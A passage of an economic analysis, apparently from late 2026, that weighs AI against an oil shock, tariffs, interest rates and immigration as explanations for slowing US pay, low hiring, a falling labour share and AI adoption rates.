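Inflation has also spread beyond energy. Core prices rose 0.3% in each of the three months to October, an annual rate of 3.7% and the fastest three-month pace of the year. Prices for services excluding housing and energy rose 0.4% in October, led by transport, medical care and insurance. Marketplace's *Inflation worsened in September. Blame energy prices — mostly* (2026) identifies petrol and diesel as the main cause, but not the only one.

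Tariffs are another cause, but they probably explain more about the level of prices than about the rise in inflation in 2026. If a tariff raises the price of a $100 toaster to $110 and the price stays there, the toaster's annual inflation rate is 10% for a year and then zero. Tariffs would keep pushing inflation up only if they kept rising or if shops passed on old ones slowly.

The effect of tariffs on inflation does not appear to have been growing just before the war. Official annual inflation fell from 3.0% in September 2025 to 2.4% the following February, although the shutdown makes the figures for that period less reliable. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's first set of tariffs, and Fortune reported in July that companies had received $71 billion in refunds and were using the money to offset inflation from the war. The refunds may have reduced the effect of the oil shock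 on prices without making imported goods cheaper. By then, Trump was turning to other legal powers to impose new tariffs, starting with 25% on Brazil.

### Why pay growth slowed

Edwards attributes the slowdown in wage growth mainly to the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates about four years ago to bring down inflation. With fewer jobs to fill, employers have less need to outbid one another for staff. Wage growth has slowed steadily since the rate increases began, while inflation has slowed and picked up twice.

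The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by another quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, then left them unchanged in late October (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). The September rise came too late to explain a slowdown that was already visible in the spring, but it could hold back pay in 2027. Edwards points out that high interest rates do little to curb price rises caused by tariffs or a war in the Middle East, but still hurt workers. This is a milder version of the dilemma the Federal Reserve faced in the 1970s.

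Weak hiring can also slow raises for people who already have jobs. An electrician with an offer from another firm can take it or use it to get a raise, and her employer may pay her colleagues more so that they don't start looking. When few firms are hiring, employers have less reason to give these raises. Edwards describes workers who dislike their jobs but don't feel confident that they could start another one. Their employers can keep them with smaller raises, even without layoffs. This would produce slow pay growth alongside the low unemployment that the United States still has.

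Changes in wage growth show up early in job advertisements, because employers adjust the pay they offer new hires before they adjust everyone else's. Advertised pay on Indeed rose only 2.4% in the year to June. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that growth in advertised pay tends to run about seven months ahead of the Employment Cost Index, which would mean that official wage growth keeps slowing until early 2027.

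Baker sees signs that wage growth is picking up. He finds that average pay from September to November grew at an annual rate of 3.6% from the previous three months, compared with 3.0% over the whole year. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the rate was 4.4%. He warns that these figures are erratic and subject to large revisions. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, concludes from the same jobs report that wage growth continued to slow. Both can be right, because year-over-year growth can keep falling for a while after the monthly pace picks up. Even at 3.6%, pay would be growing no faster than core prices have recently.

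Another possible explanation is that an unusual pay boom after the pandemic is ending. Restaurants and warehouses had to raise pay quickly then to find staff, and they no longer do. Wage growth slowed most in transport and warehousing, in property and leasing, and in hotels and restaurants, falling by more than one percentage point in each. Hiring Lab notes that the largest slowdowns came where pay had been rising fastest. The gap between the industries with the fastest and slowest wage growth narrowed from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5 in a year.

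Pay is also slow to respond to prices. Many employers review salaries once a year, so a raise agreed in January 2026 could not have accounted for petrol prices in April. If the higher prices last, workers may win larger raises at the next review. But an oil shock also raises most firms' costs, so employers may be less able to grant those raises.

### Does the pattern fit AI?

Slower nominal pay growth accounts for about a third of the drop in real wage growth to June and about half of the drop to September. Those shares are a rough upper limit on AI's direct role, because they assume AI caused the entire slowdown in nominal pay. Its true share should be much smaller, since interest rates and weak hiring clearly contributed too. The limit would be too low only if AI had reduced nominal pay growth by more than the whole slowdown while something else raised it.

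The timing of the slowdown does little to show whether higher interest rates or AI caused it. Wage growth began to cool around 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates, and ChatGPT was released in November of that year.

The industry pattern is more informative, and it counts against AI as the main cause. Today's AI is most useful for work done at a computer, so if it were driving the slowdown, pay should have weakened most in software, finance and professional services. Yet pay slowed sharply in industries where people still drive lorries, pack boxes and serve food. However, industry averages can hide changes in particular jobs. For example, a bank could be paying its tellers more and its junior analysts less.

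Evidence on which workers lost most also counts against AI as the cause, though there is less of it. In 2025, real wages fell for low-wage workers and rose modestly for middle- and high-wage workers, according to CHN's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are well paid, so if AI were pushing wages down, middle- and high-wage workers should have been affected first.

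In the year to May 2026, production and nonsupervisory workers received slightly larger raises than employees as a whole, 3.6% against 3.4%. But the Bureau adjusts their pay with a separate price index, based on what wage earners and clerical workers buy. That index rose 4.4%, against 4.2% for the one used for all employees, which offset the larger raises. Goldman also expected poorer households to suffer most, because food and energy take a bigger share of their budgets. Baker finds that restaurant workers' pay has since outpaced inflation, rising 4.4% over the year to November.

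AI could still be having a smaller effect. Some exposed jobs, such as data entry and customer service, are poorly paid. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI may also take work in shops and restaurants, where the extra competition would hold down pay. But that would take large numbers of workers, and wage growth in restaurants is rising, which would be unlikely if that many had moved there.

### AI's effect on prices

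The AI investment boom could also be reducing real wages by making electricity, chips and borrowing more expensive. Brown says both the boom and tariffs are putting pressure on costs, but does not estimate how much the boom contributes.

Higher electricity prices probably explain only a small part of the 0.7-point increase in inflation between September 2025 and September 2026. If households spend 2.5% of their budgets on electricity, a 10% rise in its price would add 0.25 percentage points to consumer prices, even if data centres caused all of the rise. To explain the entire increase in inflation through household bills, the annual rise in electricity prices would have had to speed up by 28 percentage points. Shops and factories also pass on some of their electricity costs, which would make the full effect larger, but probably not by enough to explain much of the increase.

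Households buy chips mainly inside other products, such as phones, computers and cars. If chips make up a tenth of a laptop's cost and their price doubles, the laptop becomes about 10% more expensive. Buyers would notice, but laptops are a small part of most families' spending.

The consumer price index does not include interest payments, so a more expensive car loan does not lower measured real wages, though it leaves the borrower with less to spend. Barr's argument that AI investment pushes up interest rates therefore applies mainly to pay growth rather than inflation. If data centres compete with housebuilders and small firms for loans, those firms may expand less and hire fewer people, which may slow pay growth. Part of the slowdown that economists attribute to high interest rates could then be an indirect effect of AI.

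The timing of inflation also suggests that AI investment has not lowered real wages much by raising prices. Barr was already discussing an AI investment boom in February 2026, when inflation was 2.4%, but inflation didn't jump until March, with the war. AI investment is more likely to explain some of the slower, broader rise in core prices since the summer, though tariffs and fuel costs could also explain it.

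AI could also have the opposite effect, significantly lowering inflation by saving labour. If AI raised output per hour by an extra 1% in a year, labour made up 60% of firms' costs, and firms passed the whole saving on to customers, inflation would be about 0.6 percentage points lower. That would have closed most of September's gap between pay growth and inflation.

If something like this is already happening on a smaller scale, real wages would have fallen further without AI. Core inflation of 2.6% in September is consistent with that, since nobody knows what it would have been without AI. But the recent rise in services prices is some evidence against the savings already reaching customers, because services include much of the office work that AI can do. Insurance is the one major sector where Baker finds a plausible case for substantial job losses from AI. Its employment fell 2.6% over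 the year to November, but insurance was among the services that pushed prices up in October. Premiums depend heavily on the cost of repairs and medical treatment, so they could rise even if insurers spent less on staff. Insurers may also be keeping the savings as profit.

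## Do output, jobs and productivity point to recession, stagflation or AI?

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In November employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The table compares the direction of the main measures over the past year with the direction expected from each kind of shock.

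| | Past year | Fall in spending | Oil or tariff shock | Labour-saving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Output | Up | Down | Down | Up |
| Productivity | Up, at about its usual pace | Down at first | Down | Up |
| Unemployment | Down | Up | Up | Up, at least for a time |
| Labour share | Down | Often up at first | Unclear | Down |

Neither recession, stagflation nor AI explains the data on its own. Each should have raised unemployment, which fell instead. All three change how many workers employers want, but the number of people available for work has also changed, and that explains most of the mismatch.

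### Output

An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output rose by about 1.1% between the second and third quarters. In the three quarters before the third, the annual rates were 0.2%, 2.5% and 2.2%, according to Brown's chart and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output therefore grew by about 2.3% over the year to the third quarter, roughly half the headline rate.

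That is still too much growth for a recession or for stagflation. Weak growth and rising inflation also came at different times. Output barely grew in the last quarter of 2025, partly because government spending and exports fell, but inflation was easing then. By the time the Iran war pushed inflation up, growth had picked up.

Mild stagflation was a more reasonable diagnosis in August 2026. Inflation had passed 4% in May, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated at the time that growth was 2.1% in the first quarter and 1.5% in the second. It has since raised both figures, and within a month it raised its third-quarter estimate from 3.4% to 4.3%.

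The third quarter ended in September, so its data would not show a downturn that began in October. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled that month, although Brown also reports a 0.7% jump in personal income.

Strong output doesn't show that AI is replacing workers either, because some of the growth came from firms spending on data centres and software. Building a data centre adds to output just as building a hotel does, whether or not its computers ever do work that people do now.

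### The Sahm rule

Because the NBER can take a year to announce a recession, forecasters look for quicker signals. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a well-known one that needs only the unemployment rate. As Sahm defines it in *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a recession has started when the average rate over three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. The monthly rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), together with November's 4.0%, give:

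- Average for September to November: (4.2 + 4.1 + 4.0) ÷ 3 = 4.10
- Lowest earlier average, for June to August: (4.2 + 4.1 + 4.1) ÷ 3 = 4.13
- Sahm reading: 4.10 − 4.13 = −0.03

Unemployment would have to average 4.6% over three months to reach the Sahm rule's recession threshold. The indicator was much closer to the threshold a year ago, at 0.43, according to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

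The rule can also fail. Sahm's real-time series reached 0.53 in July 2024, but no recession followed. Immigration is a likely reason, because people who arrive and start looking for work raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job. If people are now leaving the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one), unemployment could stay low while employers cut back, and the rule could miss a recession.

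### How jobs and unemployment fell together

The jobs figure and the unemployment rate come from different surveys. In November the household survey, which supplies the unemployment rate, showed 22,000 more people in work and 178,000 fewer in the labour force, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*. Applying those changes to October's official figures gives:

| | October | November |
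|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 170,683,000 | 170,505,000 |
| Employed | 163,615,000 | 163,637,000 |
| Unemployed | 7,068,000 | 6,868,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.14% | 4.03% |

If those 178,000 people had kept looking for work without finding any, the rate would have been 4.13%. Nearly all the fall therefore came from the smaller labour force. Gould says unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons.

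None of these monthly changes is large enough to be reliable. The payroll survey has a margin of error of about 122,000 jobs, so the true figure for November probably lies between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the gain of 90,000 that forecasters expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the margin for the unemployment rate at about 0.3 percentage points, three times November's fall. Revisions can also be large. The Bureau first reported 29,000 new jobs for September, then 60,000, then 3,000.

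The change over a year is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that hardly any of the fall in unemployment came from more people finding work. In November 2025, 7.8 million people were unemployed, a rate of 4.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Since then the number has fallen by about 900,000, while the labour force has shrunk by 1 million, as Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The comparison is inexact because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January. In the extreme case where all 1 million people were still looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, the same as a year earlier.

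Retirement and emigration explain the missing workers better than AI does. In Barr's "jobless boom", people drop out of the labour force because AI has left employers with no use for them, but the official figures show little sign of that. About 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job in October, the same as in June, and only 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available. The employment rate at ages 25 to 54, which retirement hardly affects, was 80.7% in March 2026, exactly its 2024 average according to Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*.

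### How many new jobs does the economy need?

Breakeven job growth is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate unchanged. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) starts from the number of jobs consistent with a stable labour market:

jobs = adult population × share in the labour force × (1 − normal unemployment rate) × survey adjustment

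The adjustment allows for the different ways in which the two surveys count employment. Breakeven is the monthly change in the result.

The official adult population grew by about 129,000 a month between June and October 2026. With 61.9% of adults in the labour force, keeping unemployment at 4.1% would require about 77,000 new jobs a month, leaving out the survey adjustment. If retirements lowered the share in the labour force by 0.02 percentage points a month, a change too small to notice in any one month, about 55,000 of the 276 million adults would leave the labour force each month. Breakeven job growth would then fall to about 24,000 a month.

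Immigration has changed breakeven even more. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou used immigration court records to estimate that departures of unauthorised immigrants exceeded arrivals by 55,000 a month in the second half of 2025. Based on this work, the Dallas Fed estimates that breakeven peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023, fell to about 10,000 by July 2025, and averaged −3,000 from August to December. At that level, the economy could lose about 3,000 jobs a month without unemployment rising.

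Lichtenberg reports higher estimates from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics and from BofA Global Research, part of Bank of America.

| Estimate | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed | 250,000 (2023) | −3,000 (late 2025) |
| Dallas Fed, with participation held constant | 160,000 (2023) | 30,000 (end of 2025) |
| BofA | 75,000 (2024) | 20,000 |
| Oxford Economics | Over 200,000 (2022–23) | 50,000 (August 2026) |

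Gould calculates that payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November. That is well above the Dallas and BofA estimates of breakeven and just below Oxford's. Oxford expects breakeven to reach zero in 2027.

The estimates differ partly because the size of the population is uncertain, as many immigrants leave the country without any record. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate a net loss of 548,000 unauthorised immigrants in 2025, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 365,000. During the earlier surge in immigration, the Chicago Fed found that using a different population estimate could change the breakeven estimate by up to 66,000 jobs a month.

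The lowest Dallas figure is also partly circular, because it uses a smoothed version of actual labour force participation. If people stop looking for work because firms won't hire them, breakeven falls and weak job growth looks adequate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily separate such effects from others in real time. Holding participation constant avoids this problem but ignores ordinary retirement.

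Dallas Fed researchers considered the slow job growth of 2025 consistent with a balanced labour market, while the Chicago Fed found that it was below breakeven, the rate needed to hold unemployment steady. The Chicago Fed's finding fits better because unemployment rose that year. It finds that job growth was back above breakeven by the second quarter of 2026.

The fall in unemployment since then, from 4.6% to 4.0%, allows a rough check. Spread over a year, it equals about 85,000 people a month. Payroll growth averaged 48,000 a month in the 12 months before October, so the economy could have lost roughly 35,000 jobs a month and still kept unemployment at 4.6%. An error of 0.3 percentage points in the change in unemployment would move this result by about 43,000, so breakeven could be positive or negative, but Oxford's figure of 50,000 looks too high.

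With breakeven job growth this low, a month of job losses is no longer alarming by itself. Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, calculate that payrolls are almost as likely to fall as to rise in any given month, even if the economy is growing at its potential. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) quotes them as expecting that payrolls could fall by 100,000 in one or more months of 2026. February's loss was larger, at 156,000.

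### Few hires and few layoffs

Jobs can be hard to find even when unemployment is low. In one hypothetical town, 100 people become unemployed each month and take three months to find work. In another town of the same size, 60 people become unemployed each month and take five months. Both towns have 300 people unemployed at any time. Workers in the second town are less likely to lose their jobs, but those who do have a much harder time finding another.

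The United States has become more like the second town. Rainey quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, calling it a "low hire, low fire" situation. In November 2026, about 1.9 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. That was 28% of the unemployed, up from 24.3% a year earlier and 20.4% in May 2025, according to the National Employment Law Project's *November Jobs Report*.

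The number of long-term unemployed was also 1.9 million in November 2025. Their share of all unemployed people rose over the following year because fewer people were becoming unemployed, which cut the number out of work for shorter periods from about 5.9 million to 5.0 million.

Laura Ullrich of Indeed Hiring Lab calls 28% the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to Lichtenberg. That can be true only if slow recoveries count as part of recessions, because the share exceeded 40% in 2010 and 2011.

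A hiring freeze hurts anyone trying to get into work, such as graduates, parents returning to work and immigrants who have just received a work permit. In October, 778,000 unemployed people were looking for their first job and 2.3 million were returning after time outside the labour force. Together they made up 44% of the unemployed, about as many as had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

AI could produce this pattern, but so could high interest rates, or uncertainty about tariffs and the war.

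### Two readings of the November report

Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, gave the verdict "awesomely strong". He argues that the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want one already have one. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank expects unemployment to fall below 4% in 2027 if job growth continues on trend, and thinks workers will benefit. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli found the jobs report mixed but the labour market healthy.

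Long called the same report "shockingly weak", because few industries were hiring and inflation was wiping out the average worker's raise. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs. Health care, which had been adding about 31,000 a month, added 17,000. A month earlier, the number of people working part-time because their employer had too little work rose by 356,000.

Pay helps distinguish the two readings. If firms were short of workers, they should be bidding up wages. Instead, annual wage growth was the slowest since May 2021, according to Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor. The pick-up Baker noticed in recent months would support Weinberg's reading if it lasted. For now, the evidence fits better with labour demand and supply shrinking at once, which is how Nicole Bachaud, an economist at the job site ZipRecruiter, describes the market.

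### Is growth with few new jobs a sign of AI?

Output can grow only if people work more hours or produce more per hour. In 2023, breakeven, the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady, was about 250,000 a month, or about 1.9% a year. With productivity growth of 2.1%, output would have had to grow by about 4% a year to support that many jobs. If breakeven is now zero, the same productivity growth produces output growth of 2.1% with no new jobs. "Jobless growth" can therefore come entirely from a labour force that has stopped growing, without any change in technology.

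AI's effects would appear as faster productivity growth, which hasn't happened so far in 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is at the low end of the range for yearly growth over the past two years. Yearly growth in the second quarter was 2.2%, according to the Bureau's *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). As of the Bureau's revision in early 2026, growth had also averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

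Quarterly rates can give a very different impression from growth over a full year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, which some readers may remember as evidence of an AI boom. On the same figures, productivity rose only 1.9% over the year. In the second quarter of 2026, the annual rate was 1.4%, lower than the yearly figure.

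Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) is more open to an AI effect. It notes that output has outpaced hours for several quarters, and sees an emerging structural shift that could reflect greater efficiency, better use of existing workers or early gains from AI. But output normally grows faster than hours, because the difference is productivity growth, so only a widening gap would suggest something new. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration in productivity to the beginning of 2023 and puts its average growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. That start is too early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT was only a few weeks old. Productivity growth has also slowed since, while AI has improved and spread.

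Some of the growth without hiring also came from longer hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average private-sector working week rose from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 a year later. Total hours rose 1.3%, and nearly half of that increase came from the longer week. A firm that wanted more work done but was reluctant to hire would lengthen its employees' hours in this way.

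The industry figures don't suggest that AI is widely replacing office workers either. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Unemployment among degree holders aged 25 and over was 2.6%. The information sector, which includes software publishing and the media, lost 33,000 jobs from August to October, and finance lost 13,000. AI could account for some of those losses, but they are small compared with the gains elsewhere in office work. November's largest losses were in hotels and restaurants, where AI can do little of the work.

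National totals can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. If AI let firms produce the same output with 0.1% fewer workers, about 160,000 people would lose their jobs or never get one, yet productivity would rise by only 0.1%. The Bureau's revision in early 2026 changed average productivity growth by twice that much. An effect this small would be invisible in the totals, but severe if it fell mainly on young programmers. The oil shock may also be holding productivity down and hiding some of AI's contribution.

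### The labour share

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people, firms and the government earn from production in the country. If the share stays this low, 2026 will be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

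Automation should lower the labour share, so this is the figure that looks most like AI. But a little algebra shows how many other things can lower it:

labour share = (pay per hour × hours) ÷ (price × output) = real pay per hour ÷ output per hour

The share falls whenever real pay grows more slowly than productivity, whatever the reason. Here are two invented economies that both start with a labour share of 50%:

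| | Oil shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | +3% | +3% |
| Prices | +4% | +1% |
| Real pay per hour | −1% | +2% |
| Output per hour | +1% | +4% |
| Labour share | Falls to 49% | Falls to 49% |

Workers get poorer in the economy with the oil shock and richer in the other, but the labour share is the same in both. The United States in 2026 looks more like the economy with the oil shock, because real wages are falling and productivity growth is ordinary.

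Subtracting productivity growth of 2.1% from the fall in real wages does not give the change in the labour share. Real wages are adjusted for consumer prices, while the labour share depends on the prices of what the country produces. If the price of imported coffee doubles, American workers can buy less, but American firms earn no more, so the labour share need not change. But the United States produces a lot of oil, so a higher oil price raises the income of the oil companies' owners. These companies have hired hardly anyone, so the labour share falls. Hourly earnings also leave out benefits such as health insurance, which the labour share includes.

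Tariffs can lower the labour share too, because gross domestic income includes import duties. Suppose wages are $50 out of a gross domestic income of $100, and firms pass on $1 of new duties to their customers. Income rises to $101, and the labour share falls to 49.5% without any change in pay or profits.

AI can lower labour's share of gross income even without replacing any workers. Gross income includes depreciation, which is the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a country that fills data centres with them will have more depreciation and a lower labour share.

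## Is AI used widely enough, and for long enough, to move the labour market?

AI can change employment only where people use it, or where employers hold off hiring because they expect to use it soon. Recent estimates of the share of American firms or workers using it range from 25% to 57%. The range is wide because the surveys count different things. Most of the use they find is light.

### Who counts as a user

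The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, asks workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the second quarter of 2026, 45% said they did, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regular poll of employees, records how often they use AI.

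*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for an AI product in October 2026. Ramp supplies businesses with payment cards and expense software, and its figure is based on their spending.

| Measure | Who is counted | What counts as use | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firms | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
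| RPS | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Gallup | Employees | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees | A few times a week or more | 32% |
| Gallup | Employees | Daily | 16% |
| Ramp index | Ramp's customers | A payment for AI that month | 56.8% |

Much of the gap between the Census figure and the worker surveys comes from counting firms instead of people. If a town has a hospital that employs 900 people and nine shops that employ ten each, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of the town's employers use AI, but 91% of its workers work for one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate had reached 40.7% by October 2026, according to Willison (2026)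 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

Weighting employers by size still doesn't show how many of their staff use AI. The Census survey also misses a shop assistant who asks ChatGPT for help on her own phone, unless whoever fills in the form knows about it.

Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that payment data also miss free tools and count subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's data are more useful for showing how concentrated the spending is. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. These top firms, largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the businesses Ramp tracks. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can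 assign to a department. If AI is already replacing workers on a large scale, programmers at these companies are among the first workers to examine.

Executives' own use of AI is also light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it.

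AI use at work is probably still growing, though survey results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) notes that one recent worker survey, by Hartley and colleagues, found a decline, while the RPS and Gallup found continued increases. The Census and Ramp figures have also risen.

### From ChatGPT to agents

The table below shows adoption since the launch of ChatGPT. The last column gives the share of all working hours in which people used generative AI. This share is a better guide than the number of users to how much work AI could have affected.

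| | Workers using AI | Firms using AI | Working hours assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Very few | Very few | Close to 0% |
| 2023 | 21% | 3.7% | Under 2.5% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31–33% | About 6% | 4.1% |
| Late 2025 | 41% | About 10%, or 17% on the new question | Between 4.1% and 6.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45% | About 20% | 6.3% |

The figures for workers come from the RPS, except the 2023 figure, which is Gallup's count of people who used AI at least occasionally, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The early figures for firms come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The 2024 figure for firms is calculated from the 68% growth over the following year that Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began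 asking whether they used it in any business function. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could now answer yes, so much of the jump that month came from the change in wording.

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the share of working hours in which people used AI in 2024 and 2026. Nobody measured this share in 2023, but an upper limit can be estimated. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 52% of employees used AI at least occasionally by the second quarter of 2026. If the 21% who did so in 2023 had used it as heavily as the 2026 users, they would have used it in about 2.5% of all working hours (6.3 × 21 ÷ 52). The true figure was probably lower, because the tools were weaker then.

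AI was used so little in late 2022 and 2023 that it is a poor explanation for a broad fall in hiring then. It could still have affected hiring in a few occupations, such as programming, where a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, was available before ChatGPT. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which surveys of AI use would not detect.

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies were also selling agents, which can carry out multi-step jobs, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, with little supervision. Kharazian dates the fastest growth in engineering teams' spending to early 2026. The ADP payroll records end in June, so they cover only the first months of that growth.

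The RPS asks workers whether they use AI at work, so it could miss an agent that has replaced a worker, such as one in a call centre. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looks for such agents in Ramp's records by checking whether businesses use AI at weekends. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

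The weekend figures are consistent with more use by agents than that suggests. An agent that ran evenly all week would do a seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on Sunday. If people used no AI at all on Sundays, these agents could account for up to 44% of all use (Sunday's 6.3% share divided by 14.3%). The real share must be lower, since some people work on Sundays. But an agent that answers customers' questions is busiest when customers are, so its use could follow the working week without any employee directing it. Customer service teams made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June.

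### How exposure scores work

Most studies of AI and jobs rely on exposure scores rather than data on who uses AI. Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known scores in 2024. They had people and an AI model judge each task listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. A task counts fully if a model as good as GPT-4 could, by itself, at least halve the time the task takes. It counts half if the model would need extra software to do so, such as a program that connects the model to a company's records.

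For example, a job might have ten tasks. The model alone could halve the time for two of them, and with extra software it could halve the time for four more. It could not save that much time on the other four. The job's score is (2 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Leaving out the tasks that need extra software would lower the score to 0.2, and counting them in full would raise it to 0.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give these tasks half weight in their main results.

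The scores are judgements about what GPT-4 could do, and models have improved greatly since. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) mentions later research that applied the same method to newer models and got notably different scores.

They also tested the scores against workers' reported use of AI. From August 2025 the RPS showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they used AI for. The middle version of the score accounts for 40% of the differences in adoption between occupations. The version that leaves out extra software accounts for less than 5%. The next table compares actual use with the adoption that the most generous version would predict.

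| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The surprising figure for construction equipment operators may be a fluke, because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. The low use in clerical jobs is a clearer pattern. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and fixed procedures keep clerical workers from using AI, while people in high-use jobs have more freedom to decide how they work.

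A receptionist could lose her job to AI without ever using it. If her employer installed an automated phone system that she never touched, the survey would still record her as a non-user. Low use among clerks might therefore mean that AI affects their jobs less than their scores imply, or that it is replacing them without helping them first. The recent growth in customer service spending is a reason to monitor the second possibility.

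Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) describes a different kind of score, from Anthropic, that starts from records of what people ask chatbots. A task scores highly if AI could in theory do most of it, it appears in Anthropic's usage data, and people mostly hand it over to AI instead of working on it with AI. A job's score weights each task by the time workers spend on it. On this measure, 40% of American workers are in jobs that score zero, and fewer than 10% are in jobs that score 0.4 or more out of 1.

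Usage records differ greatly between chatbots. In early 2025 computing and mathematical jobs accounted for more than a third of queries to Anthropic's Claude, though only 3.4% of workers hold such jobs. But Crane and Soto note that only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were about programming. Both sets of records leave out business accounts, where much of the work may happen.

The records also rarely show what the user does for a living. If a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract, the software that sorts the chats may file it under editing, which raises the score for editors. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues found that the mix of tasks in the RPS had low correlations with the mix in records from OpenAI (0.11), Anthropic (0.34) and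 Microsoft (0.10), where 1 would be perfect agreement.

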